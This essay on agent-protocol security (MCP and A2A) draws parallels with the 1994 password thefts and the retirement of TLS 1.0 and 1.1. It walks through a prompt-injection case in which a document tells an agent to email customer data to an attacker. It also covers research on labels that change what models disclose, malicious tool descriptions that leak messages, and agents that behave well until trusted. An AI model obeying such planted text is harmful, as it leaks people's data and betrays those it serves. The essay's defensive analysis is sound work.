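A checks the signature on B's card with a key it already trusts, and checks B's server certificate. B checks A's token. The record then crosses the network over an encrypted connection. A sniffer like those used in 1994 would capture only unreadable data, and forging A's address would not get anyone past B's login.

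B opens the repair report, where someone has hidden an instruction for any AI agent reading it to send the customer's details to an outside address. B's model receives the task, the record and the report as text, and cannot reliably distinguish A's instructions from sentences in a document. If it follows the hidden instruction, B emails the record to the attacker. B uses its own valid login to send the email, which may also travel over an encrypted connection.

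The data leaked even though the encryption and identity checks worked. A stronger cipher would not have prevented this, because B was meant to read the record, and a stricter identity check would have correctly confirmed B's identity. A would probably not notice the leak, because A2A does not show A which tools B uses.

Encryption had a similar limit in San Diego, where a secure connection to the center could not protect a password that had already crossed another network in cleartext. But the intruder there needed access to a network or machine along the way, while the attacker in this example only had to get a document to an agent that would read it.

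### How one line in a record changed what models sent

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) studied A's side of such an exchange. In each trial, a model received an invented customer record through MCP and decided once whether to send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. The model's instructions prohibited sending confidential, internal or sensitive content without explicit authorization.

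Each record appeared with a header marking it confidential, with no header, and with a header marking it public and fine to share. A program checked whether the model's message contained an exact copy of any of six values: the customer's name, email address, phone number, account number, an internal note and an access token. Mahapatra used ten records and four models, and ran each combination of record, labelling and model four times, for 480 trials. The table shows how many of the 40 trials in each group disclosed at least one value.

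| Model | Marked confidential | No header | Marked public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

The public header affected Claude the most. For all ten records, Claude disclosed more with the public header than with no header, mostly because it rarely sent a message without the public header and every message it sent contained at least one of the values. Luna sent messages in at least 36 of the 40 trials in each header condition, but copied values only from records marked public. The results can't show whether a confidential header protects data, because the models disclosed so little from records with no header.

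Mahapatra's study shows that one line of text can change what data an agent passes on, even when the data and the agent's instructions stay the same. The models had no proof of who wrote that line. An attacker who could edit the record might be able to add it, and encryption would then protect the resulting message just as well as any other. The study did not test prompt injection, since the records contained no hidden instructions and a company may well want its agents to share a record it has marked public. It also did not test a secure connection, because Mahapatra ran both protocols on a single computer with no network between them.

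An earlier experiment by Mahapatra came closer to prompt injection. In half of the trials, the remote agent's reply falsely claimed that an action already had approval and urged the model to carry it out. No model requested a tool that would change anything in any of the 319 usable trials. Mahapatra does not take this as evidence that the models can resist such messages, since the setup may have given them little reason to use those tools. The false claim did affect Claude, which stopped in 25% of the trials with the claim and 95% of those without it. When the claim was present, Claude often ran a read-only diagnostic tool instead of stopping.

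### What identity checks and permissions can do

Some researchers think better identity checks and narrower permissions would remove much of the risk. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that both agents prove their identity when they connect, and that messages carry signatures that remain valid as the messages pass through several agents. Each agent would get permissions for one task only, and these would expire when the task ended.

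In the laptop example, B might have permission only to look up the warranty and send an answer to A. Its model could still follow the hidden instruction, but the attempt to email the record would fail. Lotfi and colleagues propose similar limits for chains of agents, with each token working only at one service and only for the agent that received it. A dishonest agent in the middle could then do little with a copied token.

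This is a strong argument, because a company can narrow its own agents' permissions now, without waiting for better models. The rest of Budzyn and colleagues' design would take more cooperation, because it needs a shared ledger of identities, as well as organizations that everyone trusts to issue credentials. These could be as hard to arrange between companies as Kerberos was between universities.

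The opposing view is that the main problem is how models treat text, which no protocol for carrying the text can fix. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* argues that the industry has no real answer to prompt injection but still deploys agents. A signature can prove that A sent the repair report, but A may have forwarded it without knowing what was in it, and B's model can't use the signature to determine which sentences it should obey.

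Budzyn and colleagues accept part of this. They write that encryption, authentication and authorization are not enough, and that agents also need monitoring for unusual behavior and human approval for risky actions. They also warn that an agent may behave well until people trust it and then start behaving badly. Its identity would be the same and its signatures would still be valid.

Permissions can limit the damage from prompt injection, but an attacker can still misuse the ones an agent needs for its job. If B's job includes emailing repair shops, it needs permission to send email, and the attacker's message may look like any other. The company could restrict B to a list of known repair shops, which would stop the leak in this example. Restricting recipients is harder for a general assistant that reads a person's mail, browses the web and writes to new people every day, and much of that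 assistant's safety still depends on the model.

Repairs made in 2026 show that ordinary software can provide some protection even if a model follows a bad instruction. In a June draft on MCP's security, Mohiuddin (2026) discussed "protocol pivoting", in which an attack crosses from one protocol into another, and found that some MCP servers would fetch any web address an agent gave them without checking where it led. Someone who could steer the agent, for example through prompt injection, could use the server to reach internal systems that outsiders can't connect to.

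Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, a French government agency and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed flaws of this kind, as Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026). JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content, and only one checked the address against a list of approved sites.

In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would make this mistake. The five cases support the prediction, but they can't show how common the flaw is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it. According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin's findings on five US federal servers were still unresolved in October.

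Google's repair included lists of allowed and blocked network addresses. A server with such a list can refuse a forbidden address even if a hidden instruction has fooled the model. The list protects only that server, though, and the agent can still follow the same instruction with its other tools.

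## Who could set an end date for unsafe agent protocols

Google and JPMorgan repaired their own MCP servers, but that didn't fix anyone else's. To retire an unsafe default everywhere, somebody has to be able to refuse connections that still use it and announce when the refusals will start. San Diego could do both because it ran the computers its users wanted to reach. Nobody runs all the world's MCP servers, but four browser makers ended most use of two old versions of web encryption even though nobody ran all the world's websites in 2018.

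### How browser makers retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1

TLS 1.0 dates from 1999 and TLS 1.1 from 2006. In October 2018, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Apple announced that their browsers would stop supporting both versions around March 2020, which gave website operators about 17 months. Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) said that upgrading something so basic takes time. Mozilla knew of no specific problem with TLS 1.0 that required immediate action, and its main complaint was that the protocol did not support modern encryption methods.

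The browser makers knew how often people still used the old versions of TLS because their own software could count the connections. Chromium's *Intent to Deprecate* (2018) gives a figure of 0.5% of Chrome's encrypted web connections. Temple University's *Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari plans to disable TLS 1.0 and 1.1* (2018) gives less than 0.36% for Apple's Safari and less than 1% for Microsoft's Edge. Mozilla reported 0.1% for TLS 1.1 alone and cited an estimate that 94% of sites already supported TLS 1.2 or higher. Upgrading was also fairly easy, because a site didn't need a new certificate and could keep the old versions for visitors with old browsers.

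The warnings became harder to ignore as the date approached. Chrome first showed them only in its developer tools, then began marking affected sites "Not Secure". Mozilla's *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020) scheduled Firefox 74 for March 10, 2020. That version would block connections to these sites but give users a button to override the block.

Half a percent of connections can still involve many websites. Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* found major banks and governments among the operators that had not upgraded as the deadline arrived. Sophos' *Firefox 78 is out with a mysteriously empty list of security fixes* reported that some US government sites with coronavirus information were also behind, and that the browser makers postponed the change so people could still read them. SecurityWeek reported that Google's new date was mid-May, while Microsoft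 chose July for its new version of Edge and September for its older browsers. Mozilla dropped both TLS versions in Firefox 78, at the end of June. The planned delays ranged from about two to six months.

Many servers still accepted the old versions. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet threats, found that the share of servers supporting them fell in late 2020, rose again in 2021 and then leveled off. Continued server support mattered less than it had with SSH-1 because most browsers would no longer use the old versions unless someone changed their settings. An attacker therefore could not normally force a visitor's browser back to them.

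### Whether AI clients have the same power

TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that support MCP. These products and Anthropic's Claude come from a handful of companies. If those companies agreed to stop connecting to remote servers without a login after a set date, server operators who wanted to reach the products' users would have a strong reason to add one.

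Such a client could easily identify open servers by sending a request without a token and seeing which ones answered. This check would also catch an operator who added a login page but still accepted requests without a token, much as websites added TLS 1.2 and left TLS 1.0 running.

When Firefox refuses TLS 1.0, it protects its own user, whose traffic someone might otherwise read or change. But with an open MCP server, most of the danger is to the people whose data is on it, and a thief can connect with their own program. A refusal by ChatGPT or Claude would protect that data only if it persuaded the server's operator to act.

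Some operators would never notice the refusal. The exposed customer management system that Zhou and colleagues found was for internal use, so its owner would not have noticed ChatGPT refusing to connect, and neither would the owner of a forgotten demonstration. Companies also build private agents that connect only to their own servers, and those agents don't need the big clients.

Self-built clients weaken the big companies' position further. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), one implementer described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages. The download figures for MCP's libraries also suggest that many developers write their own software. In 2018, by contrast, hardly any website depended on visitors who had written their own browsers.

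The browser makers also started later in the transition, when 94% of sites already had the replacement. In the Fudan study, only about 59% of remote MCP servers had any authentication, even counting static keys. A more useful figure for setting a date would be the share of MCP connections that go to servers without authentication, which the client makers could measure as the browser makers did. If a few popular services account for most connections, that share may be much lower than the 41% of servers that lack authentication.

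AI client makers therefore have some of the browser makers' power, mainly over public servers that want a large audience. They have little power over private or abandoned servers, which may hold the most sensitive data.

### What maintainers, registries and gateways can refuse

MCP's maintainers could require a login on every remote server unless its operator deliberately made it public. The specification can't enforce that rule, but the official libraries could block a remote server without a login from starting unless a setting explicitly allows it. This would reach many of the developers who build their own software and don't deal with the big clients.

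The maintainers already have some of the tools they would need to set an end date. Jones explains that certain proposed changes to MCP now need matching conformance tests before they become final, so a test could check whether a server rejects clients without authorization. The notice period could follow the twelve-month minimum for deprecated features. So far, the maintainers have tightened the rules for people who use authorization but left it optional. Jones mentions no end date for open servers in describing the July 2026 release. The Agentic AI Foundation, which supports both MCP and A2A, would be a natural place for client makers to agree on one.

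Package registries have more power over local servers. npm could stop distributing a retired server instead of only labeling it deprecated. But a registry can't tell whether the person installing a package will later put it on the internet without a login. Directories of remote servers could check for this by testing each server before listing it. An operator could still run an unlisted server, but it would be harder to find.

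A gateway is a program that sits in front of one or more servers and checks each request before passing it on, as TCP Wrappers did with connections in San Diego. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, describes Microsoft's advice to put a gateway in front of any remote server that customers can reach, and to have it reject every call without a valid token meant for that server. Microsoft also recommends a registry that records each tool's definition, so that somebody notices if a trusted tool changes. With a gateway, a company can protect a dozen old servers without rewriting them, provided nobody can reach them by another route.

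Dhamsania writes that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency (NSA) independently arrived at this answer. That claim overstates the NSA's position. The NSA mentions proxies among the ordinary tools that can help, but it describes those that support MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

Cloud companies could reach some of the abandoned servers. After Mirai, internet providers could block port 23 because almost nothing but Telnet used it. Remote MCP servers use the same ports as ordinary websites, so blocking those ports would cut off the websites too. But a cloud company could scan its own customers' machines and send each customer a list of open servers, which seems to have helped at the University of Michigan in 2001. It could also require a login by default on new servers.

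### Advice from the NSA, NIST and the IETF

The NSA published its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May 2026 for organizations that use MCP, especially those that run national security systems or work for the US military. The NSA points out that many implementations have no authentication. It tells security teams to scan their networks regularly for servers that let anyone in, and to keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool. It prefers local servers for private data. It also recommends choosing servers that are still maintained, restricting what each tool can reach on the computer, and adding signatures and expiry times to messages so that attackers can't alter or replay them.

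These recommendations are sensible, but they are voluntary and have no deadline. They also leave it to each organization that uses MCP to carry them out. The NSA does call for clearer specifications, but it doesn't ask MCP's maintainers to make logins mandatory.

NIST is at an earlier stage, having launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST asked for comments on agent security by March 9 and on a paper about agents' identity and authorization by April 2. That paper may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing login standards to agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what regulators expect and buyers ask for.

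Government buyers could move faster than regulators. A procurement office can refuse to buy an agent product that accepts anonymous connections, and a large supplier would probably not maintain a less secure version for other customers. Governments would have to fix their own systems first, since government sites partly caused the TLS delay.

Three pieces of IETF work bear on agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to logins. It is a best-practice draft that an IETF working group has adopted, and its authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the login company Okta. The draft uses existing standards, including OAuth, to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. According to API Evangelist's summary of the same name, it calls static keys an antipattern, a common practice that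 people should avoid. Many remote MCP servers still rely on such keys.

Another IETF group, approved on October 22, 2026, will work on how clients find agents. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) includes protecting the information agents publish about themselves from tampering, but excludes managing agents' identities and deciding whom to trust. The group plans to submit its protocol in December 2027.

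The third effort, discussed at the July meeting, is a proposed group on communication between agents. People there voted 154 to 51 to form the group but 124 to 38 against its initial scope, according to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). These votes only measured opinion in the room. The chairs said the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but could not direct them. 137 people offered to write or review documents, but only 42 were willing to implement the protocols.

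| Who | What they ask for | Of whom | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's maintainers | OAuth rules for servers that have authorization | Developers of remote servers and clients | Only on those who choose authorization | None for open servers |
| Microsoft, in Dhamsania | A gateway that rejects calls without a valid token | Operators of remote servers | No | None |
| NSA | Scans for open servers, an inventory, restricted tools | Organizations using MCP | No | None |
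| NIST, in National Law Review | Comments on agent security and identity | The public | No | March 9 and April 2, 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Short-lived credentials instead of static keys | Developers of agents | No | None |
| IETF discovery group | A standard way to find agents | Its own participants | No | December 2027 (planned) |

None of the dates in the table is a date for refusing connections. That may be less of a weakness than it appears, because no standards body set the TLS cutoff date either. The IETF had already stopped recommending the old versions by October 2018, and the browser makers, acting on that advice, then set a deadline for dropping them.

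### No known theft on the scale of 1994

No publicly known theft through MCP or A2A seems comparable to the password thefts that led to CERT's warning of February 1994, but the evidence for this is thin. The NSA's guidance from May 2026 has a section on real-world security problems with MCP, which gives no victim counts. But the guidance is not a survey of incidents, and it can't cover any that happened after it came out.

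Several of the NSA's cases come from security researchers who were showing what an attacker could do. In one, a user's client was connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server whose tool descriptions made the client leak WhatsApp messages. To avoid suspicion, the malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. In another, GitHub's MCP server had such broad access to a user's account that a malicious tool could copy private code into a public project.

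Larger numbers exist, but they count vulnerable systems rather than compromised ones. Forkast's AI-written article *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* (2026) cites a security company's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable MCP installations. By contrast, CERT's "tens of thousands" in 1994 referred to systems whose access information intruders had already captured.

Thefts may also have gone unnoticed. The NSA says many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none, so an operator might have no record of an intruder reading the customer database. Administrators in 1994 could at least find a sniffer on a compromised machine.

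A big theft may not be necessary, though. The thefts of 1994 did not bring Kerberos or S/KEY into general use, while the browser makers retired TLS 1.0 without a comparable disaster. Nearly every site already supported a replacement, and the browser makers controlled the software visitors used.

### Mandatory logins and a published cut-off

The best argument for making logins mandatory is that people skip optional steps, as Cruz warned. If logins were mandatory, a server would reject anyone who hadn't logged in, even if its developer did nothing to secure it.

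A published end date would deal with existing servers. It gives developers something to show a manager who would rather spend the time on new features, and it caused very little disruption in San Diego. But the date has to be enforced by refusing connections that use the old protocol. The 850,000 sites Netcraft found had more than a year's notice from the biggest browser makers and still hadn't upgraded.

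Requiring a login would not stop every attack. In the WhatsApp case, the user had connected both servers on purpose, so even a perfect login on the trusted one would not have prevented the leak. The argument for a cut-off is based on open servers, which a stranger can use without tricking anyone.

The rule could exempt local servers that only the user's own application can reach, since these may not need a login. It should apply once a server accepts network connections, because even tools that developers run for themselves can be open to attack from outside. The NSA cites MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers. Until its developers fixed it, the program accepted unchecked messages that could make it run an attacker's code.

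The burden on small developers is a harder problem. Website operators could usually move to TLS 1.2 without involving their visitors, but adding OAuth to an MCP server means registering clients, handling tokens and getting every user to log in. The flaws Zhou and colleagues found suggest many operators struggle with it. A gateway or hosting company could do much of the work. The rule could also allow static keys at first. Kasselman and colleagues have good reasons to discourage them, but for a server full of customer records, even a static key is much better than no authentication. Some hobbyists would probably give up and take their servers offline, and some useful free tools would be lost.

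People also worry that early rules would lock in a poor design, and MCP's history partly supports this concern. Its maintainers recommended dynamic registration in March 2025 and deprecated it 16 months later. If they had made it compulsory, many more servers would now depend on it. Rules should therefore require a result, such as that a remote server turn away anyone it can't identify, and let the server's operator choose the method.

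That would leave the harder questions for later. At the IETF meeting, Stephen Farrell doubted that anyone had shown how to pass authorization information safely between several agents, and suggested waiting for a working example. His doubt is a good reason to hold off on mandatory rules for chains of agents, but it does little to justify letting strangers read a database.

The last objection is that a strict client may lose users to a lax one. If Claude alone refused open servers, someone whose favorite server stopped working could quickly switch to Cursor. The browser makers avoided this by announcing the same change together, so that moving to another major browser wouldn't help for long. AI companies could do the same, but there are more of them, they compete fiercely, and an open-source client could always decline to join. If the official libraries also refused open servers, many open-source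 clients would refuse them by default.

A temporary override would make the change easier for users to accept. Mozilla told website operators in *Security means more with Firefox 74* (2020) that Firefox's override button would last only a couple of release cycles, or longer in the edition for organizations. An AI client could likewise let users connect to an open server after a warning, for perhaps six months. Client makers would have to remove the button on schedule, or it would become another fallback like those that kept SSH-1 in use.
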